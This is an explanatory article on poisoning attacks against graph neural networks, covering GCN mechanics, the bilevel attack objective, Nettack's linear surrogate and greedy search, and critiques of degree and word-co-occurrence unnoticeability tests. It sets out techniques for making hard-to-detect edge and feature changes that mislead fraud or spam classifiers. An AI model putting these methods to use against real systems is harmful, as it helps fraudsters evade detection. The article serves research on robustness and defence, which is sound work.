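# Poisoning attacks on graph neural networks through edges, features and fake nodes

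## How graph neural networks classify nodes, and what it means to poison them

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that follow one another, or products that the same customers buy. The items are the nodes of a graph, and the links between them are its edges. Most nodes also have features, such as the words in a paper. These models are often used for node classification, where people have labelled a few nodes with a class and the model uses both features and links to predict the class of every other node in the same graph.

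A poisoning attack changes the data before the model trains on them. This can be easy on a network, where following a stranger or posting a link takes little effort. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) point to spammers who add false information to social networks and fraudsters who manipulate reviews and product pages. They introduced Nettack, an attack on single nodes. A year later, Zügner and Günnemann introduced Metattack, which lowers accuracy over a whole graph.

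They did not think the outcome was obvious in advance. A prediction based on many nodes might be harder to change than one based on a single item. Or a false entry at one node might spread along the links and spoil the predictions for others. Which happens depends on how the model uses the links.

### A citation network as two matrices

For a collection of $N$ scientific papers, the adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, with $A_{uv} = 1$ if a citation links papers $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. Experiments usually ignore the direction of citations, so $A$ is symmetric. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per paper and one column per word of a fixed vocabulary, with a 1 where the word occurs in the paper. The class of a paper is its research topic.

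The standard model for such data, and the one that most of the early attacks aim at, is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers it reads

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(1)}\right) W^{(2)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,(A + I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

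The product $XW^{(1)}$ turns each paper's word list into a short vector (16 numbers in Kipf and Welling's citation experiments). Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each paper's vector with a weighted sum of its own vector and those of the papers it is linked to. The ReLU function sets negative entries to zero. The second layer multiplies by $W^{(2)}$ and $\hat{A}$ in the same way to give each paper one score per class, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Row $v$ of $Z$ holds the class probabilities for paper $v$.

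Training adjusts only the two weight matrices, which all nodes share. It minimises the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes $\mathcal{V}_L$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_L} \ln Z_{v, c_v},$$

where $c_v$ is the known class of node $v$.

The identity matrix $I$ in the formula gives every node a link to itself, a self-loop. Without it, a layer would replace a paper's features with those of its neighbours. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ normalises the links. Its entry $\tilde{d}_v$ is the number of links of node $v$ plus one for the self-loop, and the link between $u$ and $v$ gets the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}$. Without these weights, a paper with a hundred citations would get far larger numbers than a paper with two. Kipf and Welling add the self-loops before normalising because adding them afterwards gives a matrix with eigenvalues of up to 2, and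 applying that matrix layer after layer can make the numbers unstable and the gradients explode or vanish. On Cora, a citation dataset, adding the self-loops first gave 81.5% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for adding them afterwards.

With these weights, a single false link can strongly affect a node that has few real ones. For example, a paper with three links has $\tilde{d} = 4$, so its own features enter with weight 1/4. A neighbour with 15 links enters with weight 1/8, while a neighbour with no other link enters with weight $1/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.35, which is more than the paper's own. Adding a link also raises the paper's $\tilde{d}$ from 4 to 5, which reduces the weights of its own features and its existing neighbours.

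Each layer passes information one step along the links. After the first layer, a paper's vector includes information from its direct neighbours. The second layer gathers those neighbours' vectors, which already include information from *their* neighbours. A two-layer GCN therefore bases its prediction for a node on the nodes at most two links away, called the two-hop neighbourhood, and a model with $K$ layers uses $K$ hops. As long as the weights stay fixed, changing a link that touches none of those nodes does not affect the prediction. Retraining after the change removes this protection, because a link near a distant labelled node can alter the shared weights used in every prediction.

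Kipf and Welling measured how much the model gains from the links by running the same network without the graph, on word features alone. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 55.1% on Cora and from 70.3% to 46.5% on Citeseer, another citation dataset, but only from 79.0% to 71.4% on the larger Pubmed graph. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) separates the effect of the graph from that of the network's depth. Adding a second layer to an ordinary network raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 55.9%. A GCN reached 70.8% with one layer and 79.8% with two, so most of the gain came from the first round of averaging over neighbours.

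The averaging helps because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class is called homophily, and the opposite tendency is called heterophily. Older methods built homophily into the training objective by penalising different predictions for linked nodes. Kipf and Welling dropped the penalty, arguing that a link may carry information other than similarity, but on a citation network their model still benefits when neighbours agree. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, regard this strength as also the main weakness, because a node's neighbours help decide its class and an attacker can therefore change the prediction for a node without touching its features or its links.

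### The test nodes are already in the training graph

In Kipf and Welling's experiment on Cora, the training data includes labels for 140 of the 2,708 papers, 20 from each of seven topics. Every training step runs over the whole graph, using the word features and links of all 2,708 papers. In this setting, called transductive learning, the nodes the model has to classify are present during training with their features and links, but without their labels. In inductive learning, the model classifies nodes that were not in the graph during training.

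Under transductive learning, an attacker who changes the test data also changes the training data. Suppose someone adds three false citations to a paper that has no label yet. The operator trains the model on the graph with the false citations included, and only then reads off the predictions. Zügner and colleagues conclude that the most common attack in other fields, which alters the input of a trained model and assumes that its weights stay fixed, is not realistic here. An attack has to work after the model has trained on the altered graph.

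According to *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), a setting in which the graph changes only at test time is, strictly speaking, inductive, with the attacker's change as the only new element. For experiments with test-time attacks, *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) therefore trains the model on a subgraph that contains only the training nodes and the links among them, and uses the full graph at test time. A model trained on the complete clean graph may simply have memorised it, and will then look robust to any later changes to the links, which *EvA* (2025) describes as a false sense of robustness. Poisoning experiments avoid this problem because the model never sees the clean graph.

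Poisoning is the right threat to consider when the operator retrains on the current graph before predicting, as in the benchmark experiments and some real systems. A platform that instead trains a model once and then scores new accounts as they register works inductively, and an attacker there would rather fool the finished model. In their survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018, since extended), Sun, Dou and colleagues call inductive learning the most realistic setting and note that few studies of attacks on nodes use it.

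### Kinds of attack

Attacks differ first in when they change the data. A poisoning attack changes it before training, while an evasion attack changes the input of a trained model whose weights stay fixed. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that leaves the model accurate on clean inputs but makes it predict the attacker's chosen class whenever the input contains a trigger, which is a feature pattern or small subgraph that the attacker has selected.

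Attackers also differ in their goals. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify chosen nodes, for example to label one fraudulent account as honest. In a global attack, which many papers call untargeted, the attacker wants to lower accuracy over all nodes, regardless of which wrong labels the model predicts. A targeted attacker does not need to control the target. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks several accounts and manipulates them to change the model's prediction for another account that the fraudster cannot access. This kind of indirect attack is impossible against a fixed image classifier, because it classifies each image separately.

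A third distinction concerns what the attacker knows. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, use three levels:

- A white-box attacker knows everything, including the parameters of the victim model, its training data and the labels.
- A gray-box attacker sees the graph and the training labels but not the victim model, and usually trains a surrogate model in its place and attacks that.
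- A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor training labels, but sees the links and features and can query the model for its outputs.

Jin and colleagues class both Nettack and Metattack as gray-box attacks. Zügner and Günnemann correctly state that their attack, Metattack, needs no knowledge of the target classifier, which a reader could mistake for a black-box claim. But in their standard experiments the attacker has the complete graph, all features and every training label. Few outsiders know that much about a social network. Zügner and colleagues defend the assumption as a worst case, useful for finding out how vulnerable a model is, and the Nettack and Metattack papers both also test attackers who see only part of the graph.

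Finally, the attacker may change the edges between existing nodes, change node features, or register fake nodes. A budget $\Delta$ caps the number of edge or feature changes.

### Training inside the objective

Zügner and Günnemann write the poisoning problem in one line. Let $G = (A, X)$ be the clean graph, $\hat{G}$ the changed one, and $\Phi(G)$ the set of all changed graphs that the budget and any other restrictions allow. The attacker looks for

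$$\min_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\hat{G})\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is the loss the attacker minimizes. In a global attack, this can be the negative of the model's classification loss. In a targeted attack, it can be the chosen node's classification margin, which is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class. The model misclassifies the node once this margin is negative. The constraint on the right describes the victim, who trains on the changed graph without knowing it was changed. If the clean graph $G$ replaces $\hat{G}$ in that constraint, the weights no longer depend on the attacker's changes, and the formula describes an evasion attack.

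Poisoning is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution to another. The attacker cannot tell how a false link will change the predictions without knowing what weights the model will learn from a graph that contains it. In principle, this requires training the model separately on every candidate graph.

The other difficulty is that links are discrete. Attacks on images can follow the gradient of the loss and change each pixel by a tiny amount, but a citation either exists or does not, so the attacker has to search over combinations of links to change. If we ignore the symmetry of the adjacency matrix, there are $\binom{N^2}{\Delta}$ ways to change $\Delta$ of its $N^2$ entries, which is on the order of $N^{2\Delta}$.

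Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical. A standard test graph with 2,810 nodes has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes whose link an attacker could add or remove. Kipf and Welling reported a training time of four seconds on the slightly smaller Cora graph. At that speed, retraining to test each change on its own would take half a year, and testing every combination of two would take about a million years. Experiments often allow a number of changes equal to 5% of the edges, or 399 on this graph.

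Every practical attack therefore uses an approximation. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) names two approaches from earlier work. An attacker can compute changes against a model with fixed weights and rely on them still doing harm after retraining, as Nettack does, or unroll the training procedure and take the gradient through all its steps, as Metattack does.

### Earlier work on the parts of the problem

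The bilevel formulation is older than attacks on graph neural networks. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) proposed it as a common framework for attacks on training data. The attacker chooses the data in the upper-level problem, and the learner fits a model to those data in the lower-level problem. The attacker's objective is the sum of how far the learned model is from the one the attacker wants and how much the data changed.

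One of their examples uses the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen between 1900 and 2000. A straight line fitted to the data slopes downward, a sign of warming, and the fictitious attacker wants to hide the slope. If the attacker minimises the total size of the changes, the best solution alters the figure for a single year. In another example, the attacker makes a classifier of wine quality depend on alcohol content alone. The optimised attack required an effort of 370 on the paper's scale, compared with 515 for a simple heuristic.

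Mei and Zhu could solve these cases because the learners were convex (support vector machines, logistic regression, linear regression) and the data continuous. Under those conditions, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, equations that hold exactly at the learner's optimum, can replace the lower-level problem, and the attacker can then optimize the data with ordinary gradient steps. They left discrete changes for future work. This method fails for a GCN, as Zügner and colleagues point out, because the links are discrete and the model has many parameters.

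Mei and Zhu's data points have no links between them. *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2013) considers linked data, but studies defence rather than attack. Collective classification labels connected objects jointly, whereas earlier research on adversaries had assumed that objects are independent. In this paper, the adversary can flip up to a fixed number of binary attributes anywhere in the network, and the method finds the classifier weights that perform best against the worst such choice. It does this by solving a convex quadratic program in polynomial time, provided that linked objects tend to share a label (homophily).

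The adversary in this model can change only attributes, not links. This is odd because Torkamani (2013), a longer project report of the same title, opens with spammers who post comments on unrelated blogs to create incoming links to their own sites.

Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Attacks Against Graph-Based Clustering*, changed the structure of a graph. They worked with records of DNS queries, the look-ups that translate internet domain names into addresses, represented as a bipartite graph (one with two kinds of nodes, where links only join nodes of different kinds). They injected noise into this graph and measured how the clusters changed. How closely this resembles the later attacks is debatable. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) counts it as an attack on graph-based clustering, and Sun and colleagues put it first in their chronological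 table of attacks, but Zügner and Günnemann object that it did not aim to generate attacks in a principled way. Clustering also involves no labels or trained classifier, so the problem of an attack objective that itself includes training did not arise in the same form.

### The standard test graphs

The two papers by Zügner and his co-authors test their attacks on the same three graphs, which many later studies also use. Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation networks. PolBlogs is a network of weblogs about US politics from the time of the 2004 election. Its nodes have no features, so the usual substitute for $X$ is the identity matrix, which identifies each node but adds no other information. Both papers use only the largest connected component of each graph, the biggest part in which a path connects every pair of nodes.

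| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Average links per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3,703 | 6 | 3.6 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | none | 2 | 27.4 |

The last column, calculated from the node and edge counts, helps in interpreting the results. An average Citeseer paper has fewer than five links, while an average political blog would keep most of its links after five changes. A budget of 5% of the edges allows about 188 changes on Citeseer and 836 on PolBlogs.

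Papers use similar or identical names for different datasets. Cora-ML is not the Cora of Kipf and Welling, which has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and a vocabulary half as large. Their Citeseer has 3,327 papers because they did not cut it down to one connected component. The share of labelled nodes also varies. Kipf and Welling train on 20 labels per class. Zügner and colleagues label 20% of the nodes and use half of these only to decide when to stop training, whereas Zügner and Günnemann label 10%. Accuracy reported on "Cora" or "Citeseer" in one paper therefore can't serve as a baseline for an attack in another, even if both use the same GCN.

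## What the attacker may change, and when a change counts as unnoticeable

The poisoning problem does not specify which changed graphs belong to the permitted set $\Phi(G)$. Zügner and colleagues define the set by limiting what an attacker can reach and applying two tests meant to keep the changes unnoticeable.

### Attacker nodes and budgets

Nettack distinguishes the target node $v_0$, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls. The attacker may edit the features of attacker nodes only, and may add or remove a link only if at least one end is an attacker node. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the target is not an attacker node, so the attacker has to work through other nodes. The Nettack experiments on influencer attacks use five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood as the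 attacker nodes.

The rule for links lets an attacker who controls a single account link it to any other account in the network, whether or not the other owner agrees. Read literally, the rule also lets the attacker in an influencer attack cut the link between an attacker node and the target, despite having no access to the target's account.

The budget $\Delta$ then limits the total number of changes:

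$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta.$$

One changed word counts as much toward the attack budget as one changed link. Zügner and Günnemann suspect that this equal weighting is wrong, because a link usually has more effect. When they let Metattack change both on Citeseer, with a budget of 10%, the retrained GCN misclassified 37.2% of the nodes, compared with 38.6% when the attack could change only links. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

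Zügner and colleagues allow $\Delta = d + 2$ changes for a single target with $d$ links when they test whether the attack carries over to other models. The budget grows with $d$ because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. Metattack has a global budget, which is 5% of the edges in the main experiments and 1% or 10% in others. No node may lose its last link, but there is no cap per node, so the attacker can make dozens of changes to one node.

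### The degree test

Zügner and colleagues doubted that a budget, especially a large one, would be enough to keep changes unnoticeable, because nobody can compare two graphs of several thousand nodes by eye as they could two images. They therefore allowed only changes that preserve certain properties of the graph, beginning with its degree distribution (the degree of a node is its number of links). In many real networks this distribution roughly follows a power law, $p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$, with many nodes of low degree and a few of very high degree.

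The test compares the degrees in the original graph $G$ with those in the changed graph $G'$. It first estimates the exponent with a formula from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*:

$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \tfrac12}\right]^{-1},$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ links. This gives one exponent for $G$, one for $G'$, and one for the two lists of degrees pooled together. The next step is a likelihood ratio that Bessi (2015), in *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions*, proposed for deciding whether two samples come from the same power law:

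$$\Lambda = -2\,\ell(\text{pooled}) + 2\,\big[\ell(G) + \ell(G')\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the degrees under the fitted power law. If one shared exponent describes both graphs about as well as two separate ones, $\Lambda$ is close to zero. Nettack may make a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. Since changing a link affects the degrees of only two nodes, the attack can update $\Lambda$ for each candidate change in constant time.

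The limit of 0.004 comes from setting the critical p-value to 0.95 instead of the customary 0.05. When two large samples come from the same power law, $\Lambda$ follows a $\chi^2$ distribution with one degree of freedom. A p-value of 0.05 would put the limit at 3.84, almost a thousand times higher, and only 5% of such pairs would exceed it. With 0.95, the limit is so low that 95% of them exceed it, each raising a false alarm. Zügner and colleagues accept this because they argue that someone looking for manipulation worries more about letting a manipulated graph pass. They cannot easily calculate how likely that mistake is, but in general it becomes rarer as false alarms become more common.

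In practice the test is less strict than this suggests. The $\chi^2$ distribution applies to two samples drawn independently, whereas an attacked graph is a copy of the original with nearly every degree unchanged. If 2,000 nodes have at least two links each and the exponent is 2, then by a rough calculation with the standard power-law density, an attacker could add about seven links between nodes of degree four before $\Lambda$ reached 0.004. That roughly covers the budget for an average paper in Cora-ML. With a larger budget, the attacker can offset these changes by adding links to nodes that have only one, since each then enters the sample at the low end and pulls the average back down.

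The power-law fit is also doubtful on small citation graphs. Clauset and colleagues found the formula for $\alpha$ accurate to about 1% when $d_{\min}$ is about 6 or more, but the average Citeseer paper has fewer than four links. They also warn that the estimate alone does not show whether the data follow a power law at all.

### A wrong sign in the printed likelihood

The log-likelihood in the Nettack paper does not match the standard density. Clauset and colleagues give the continuous power law as

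$$p(x) = \frac{\alpha-1}{x_{\min}}\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

and taking logarithms and summing over the nodes yields

$$\ell = n\ln(\alpha-1) + n(\alpha-1)\ln d_{\min} - \alpha\sum_i \ln d_i .$$

The last term is negative because high degrees are improbable under a power law. Zügner and colleagues print

$$\ell = n\ln\alpha + n\,\alpha\ln d_{\min} + (\alpha+1)\sum_i \ln d_i .$$

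In this version $\alpha$ stands for the exponent minus one, although the estimator above returns the exponent itself. More importantly, the last term has a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which would make graphs with higher degrees more likely. The sign error comes from Bessi, who writes the likelihood correctly, with $x_i^{\alpha+1}$ in the denominator, but drops the minus sign when taking the logarithm. The Nettack paper copies the formula and repeats it in the theorem on fast updates.

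In Bessi's paper, the sign error appears to be only a misprint. His first worked example compares two samples of 100,000 numbers, with fitted exponents of 1.997852 and 1.99816, and reports $\Lambda = 0.0065$. Recalculating $\Lambda$ from these exponents gives about 0.0065 with a minus sign and 0.0016 with a plus sign.

The Nettack paper contains no worked example of this kind, so readers cannot tell from the printed formulas which sign the experiments used. If they used the plus sign, the effect depends on $d_{\min}$. With an exponent near 2 and $d_{\min} = 2$, small changes give a $\Lambda$ nearly twice as large as under the standard density, which makes the test somewhat stricter than intended. With $d_{\min} = 1$, small changes never raise $\Lambda$ above zero, so they would all pass the test.

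### Which words an attacker may add

The second test concerns features. Zügner and colleagues look at which words occur together, because counting how often each word occurs in the whole collection would miss an obvious forgery in which two words appear together for the first time. The attacker may always delete a word, since that creates no new combination, but may add one only if it fits the node's existing words.

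To measure the fit, they build a second graph in which the nodes are words, with a link between two words that occur together in at least one paper. Picture a random walker who starts at one of the paper's original words, chosen at random, and takes a single step along a random link. The probability of arriving at the new word $i$ is

$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j},$$

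where $S_u$ is the set of words originally in paper $u$, $d_j$ is the number of words that co-occur with word $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ have occurred together. The highest possible value belongs to a word that has occurred with every word in the paper. The attacker may add $i$ if its probability exceeds half of that maximum.

Suppose a paper contains three words that co-occur with 50, 100 and 1,000 others. Leaving out the common factor of one third, the maximum score is $1/50 + 1/100 + 1/1000 = 0.031$, and the threshold is half of that, 0.0155. A new word that has appeared only with the first of the three scores 0.02 and passes. One that has appeared only with the other two scores 0.011 and fails. Specialised words count for more than common ones, as intended, because almost any word has appeared with a common word at some point. But this weighting also means that co-occurrence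 with a single specialised word can be enough for a new word to pass.

Zügner and colleagues list the words that Nettack changed most often in Cora-ML, with and without the tests. For papers on neural networks, the words changed with the tests on include "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which occurs in at least 25 papers of that class. Without the tests, the attack used "david", which occurs in none, and "efforts", which occurs in two. For papers on probabilistic models, the two lists differ less clearly. The tests kept out "chemical" and "robots", but "difference" and "expressed" are on both lists, and the tests permitted "reported" although only one paper in the class contains it.

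### What the limits cost the attacker

The tests for unnoticeable changes limit the attacks very little, according to both the Nettack and Metattack papers. Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack with and without its two tests and measured the effect on the surrogate model, before any retraining. The attack still succeeded with the tests on, though they did alter which changes it made. Without them, the test statistic $\Lambda$ kept growing as the changes accumulated. Zügner and Günnemann reused the degree test for Metattack and compared the accuracy of a retrained GCN on Citeseer with and without it. The test did not significantly limit the damage.

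They conclude that attackers should always respect the test, since doing so makes the changes harder to notice and has almost no downside for them. This result can also be read as a criticism of the test. If an attacker can pass it without giving anything up, an operator who relied on it would gain no protection.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, take this second view and argue that a useful measure should force attackers to do less damage if they want to stay hidden. They tried four measures from earlier work. One is the likelihood ratio on degrees, and the other three compare the distributions of degrees, of clustering coefficients (how many of a node's neighbours are linked to one another) and of the similarity between each node and its neighbours. On the Cora graph, they used a gradient-based attack to find four times as many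 harmful links as the budget allowed, then picked those that raised the measure being tested the least.

This simple selection lowered the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. The attack's effect fell by at most two percentage points, and it rose slightly under the degree likelihood ratio.

Jo and colleagues also report that the scores of attacks chosen this way stay near zero until the added links make up 5% to 12% of the edges, and that none of the measures shows a significant difference below 10%. The second finding does not directly apply to Nettack, because Jo and colleagues judge significance at a p-value of 0.05 and Nettack's limit is far lower. The first finding does not depend on the limit. As an alternative, they train a graph neural network to score each link by how much it looks like an attack, and call an attack noticeable if these scores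 separate the added links from the original ones.

### When a change alters the true class

A more serious objection is that even a few changes may alter the correct answer. Researchers took the idea of an adversarial example from images, where a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after a few pixels change. In a citation graph, however, a paper whose citations have all been replaced may no longer count as the same paper.

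Suppose a node has $d$ links, all to nodes of its own class. Counting the node itself, the true class has $d + 1$ votes. An attacker with the usual budget of $d + 2$ can add that many links to nodes of another class, and the true class loses by one vote. The margin is the same if the attacker removes some links instead of only adding them, since $k$ removals and $d + 2 - k$ additions leave $d + 1 - k$ votes against $d + 2 - k$. If some of the original neighbours already belong to the other class, a smaller budget is enough. This count is a simplification, because a GCN weights neighbours by degree and also uses features, but it shows that the budget is large enough to replace all the evidence from direct neighbours. Nettack keeps making changes until the budget runs out, even if the model already misclassifies the target.

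The degree test does not prevent this. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, describe a change that passes it. The attacker takes one link between two nodes of class 0 and another between two nodes of class 1, and swaps their endpoints so that both links join different classes. Every node keeps the same number of links, so $\Lambda$ is exactly zero. Repeating the swap turns a graph in which linked nodes share a class into one in which they mostly do not.

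To measure how often the true class changes, Gosch and colleagues generated random graphs for which the right answer is known after any change. They used a contextual stochastic block model, which produces graphs with classes and features. Each of 1,000 nodes gets one of two classes by a coin flip. Two nodes of the same class are linked with probability 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%, which gives a node about as many links of each kind as in Cora. The 21 features come from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the class, and $K$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The features reveal little about the class when $K$ is small, so the links matter, but the features alone are nearly sufficient when $K$ is 5.

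Because the recipe is known, the best possible classifier (the Bayes classifier) is also known. It picks the more probable class given the features, the links and the known labels. Gosch and colleagues treated its prediction as the true class. They added a new node to the graph, linked it to between one and $d + 2$ nodes of the other class, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. They repeated this for 1,000 new nodes on each of ten graphs per value of $K$.

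| | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy, features only | 59.0% | 68.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Best accuracy, features and links | 90.3% | 91.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| True class changes after 1 added link | 11.2% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| after 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| after 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| after $d$ | 60.0% | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| after $d+2$ | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

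At $K = 1$, Nettack's budget can change the true class of nearly every node, in line with the vote count, so a model that kept its original prediction for those nodes would be wrong. How far this applies to real citation graphs depends on how much their features reveal about a node's class. Kipf and Welling's network lost 26 percentage points of accuracy on Cora without the links, which suggests that Cora is closer to the left side of the table than the right, although their model also had very few labels to learn from.

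Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its prediction after the true class has changed. To measure this, they count how many link changes a model withstands, relative to the node's degree, and calculate what share of this apparent robustness lies beyond the point where the true class changes. For a GCN at $K = 0.5$ with a budget of $d$, the share was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features, and 11.4% under Nettack. All the graph neural networks they tested were over-robust where links mattered. A network that ignores links would look perfectly robust by the conventional measure, because no change to the links affects its predictions.

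They also found that label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, is a partial remedy. Applying it to the GCN's predictions reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy. They proved that accuracy and robustness need not conflict if robustness is required only up to the point where the true class changes, because the Bayes classifier is then optimal for both.

The experiment tests evasion attacks on a trained model that classifies newly added nodes, so it does not show what happens when the operator retrains on the changed graph. The experiment's graphs also have only two classes and simple features. No Bayes classifier is available for the real Cora-ML graph, so Gosch and colleagues could only observe that the GCN often withstood several times as many weak changes as a node has links. For nodes with a single link, the median was more than ten changes. They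 conjecture that much of this is over-robustness. Jo and colleagues consider the method difficult to extend to real graphs.

### In defence of the worst-case budget

Someone who wants to keep the budget of $d + 2$ can reply that a node's true class does not depend on the graph. A paper about neural networks is still about neural networks after someone attaches eight false citations to it. The false citations change the most probable class given the evidence, but the attacker has falsified that evidence. On this view, the attack has fooled the Bayes classifier in the experiment as well.

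This is convincing for citations but less so for accounts. Gosch and colleagues mention an attacker who takes over a social media user's clean account and tries to remain undetected. If the account now links mainly to spammers, it has become a spam account, and a model that still rates it as honest is making the mistake they describe. Whether changing links alters the true class therefore depends on what the labels mean, which the budget does not capture.

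A second reply is that the operator suffers the same loss in both cases. If a fraudster can pass as an honest customer by adding $d + 2$ links, that is worth knowing, whatever a perfect classifier would have predicted. But the remedy differs, because when the links really do favour the wrong class, training a better model on the same data will not help much, and the operator has to check the links or rely more on other information.

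The experiments of Gosch and colleagues also partly support the worst-case budget. The budgets that include graphs whose true class has changed also include genuine adversarial examples, where the model errs although the true class is unchanged. Under a strong attack, conventional robustness ranks models in the same order as the corrected measure, but under weak attacks the order can change considerably. Comparisons between models under a strong attack are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers, and a success after one or two changes is better evidence of a flaw in the model than a success after $d + 2$ changes.

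## Attacking one node: Nettack

An attacker who wants the model to misclassify one paper or account has thousands of possible changes to choose from, even within these limits. Nettack finds harmful changes without retraining the victim model for each one. Zügner and colleagues train a simpler model once, on the clean graph, and search for the changes that hurt that model most. They train the victim model on the changed graph only after the search, to check whether the changes harm it too.

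### A linear model in place of the victim

The simpler model, the surrogate, is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU function. Its two weight matrices then multiply into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores of all nodes are

$$\hat{A}^2 X W.$$

*SGC*, a simplified GCN, works in a similar way, as *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) points out.

$W$ has one row per word and one column per class. Row $u$ of $XW$ adds up the weights of the words in paper $u$, which gives the paper one score per class. The output for the target $v_0$ is a weighted sum of the scores of all papers within two hops, itself included, where $[\hat{A}^2]_{v_0 u}$ is the weight of paper $u$. Changing a link therefore alters only $\hat{A}^2$, and changing a word in a paper alters only that paper's scores.

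The attack also leaves out the softmax. In terms of log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts the same amount from every class, so it does not affect the difference between two classes. The attacker tries to maximise the surrogate loss

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0 c} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}},$$

where $c_{\text{old}}$ is the target's class on the clean graph. This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, so the surrogate misclassifies the target once the loss is positive.

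### The search

Nettack proceeds as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and keep $W$ fixed from then on.
2. List every link and every feature that the attacker nodes can change without failing the tests for unnoticeable changes.
3. For each change on the list, compute the loss the surrogate would have after it.
4. Apply the change with the highest loss, whether it concerns a link or a feature.
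5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the changed graph until the budget is spent.
6. Train the victim on the final graph.

The list of permitted words stays the same throughout, because the test compares each new word with the paper's original ones. Nettack has to repeat the degree test at every step, because the result depends on the changes made so far. On their project page, Zügner and colleagues list the wrong sign in the printed likelihood as an erratum and say they also corrected it in the code (December 2021), which suggests that the original experiments ran with the wrong sign.

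### Scoring a change without recomputing the matrix

To score a link change, Nettack needs the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ as it would be after the change. Computing the whole matrix again for every candidate would take too long. Zügner and colleagues therefore derive a rule for updating single entries, which can be put as follows. Count every node as one of its own neighbours, and let $C_{uv}$ be the set of neighbours that $u$ and $v$ then have in common. The entry for $u$ and $v$ is

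$$[\hat{A}^2]_{uv} = \frac{T_{uv}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u\tilde{d}_v}}, \qquad T_{uv} = \sum_{k \in C_{uv}} \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_k}.$$

Adding or removing the link between $m$ and $n$ changes only the degrees of these two nodes, and no other node can enter or leave $C_{uv}$. The attack therefore subtracts the old contributions of $m$ and $n$ from $T_{uv}$ and adds the new ones. With primes for the values after the change,

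$$T'_{uv} = T_{uv} \;-\! \sum_{k \in C_{uv} \cap \{m,n\}} \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_k} \;+\! \sum_{k \in C'_{uv} \cap \{m,n\}} \frac{1}{\tilde{d}'_k},$$

and dividing $T'_{uv}$ by the square root of $\tilde{d}'_u\tilde{d}'_v$ gives the new entry.

Scoring one link takes the same few operations however large the graph is, because the target's row has non-zero entries only for its two-hop neighbourhood. Nettack updates that many entries and multiplies them by the stored votes $XW$, which gives the surrogate's exact loss after the change.

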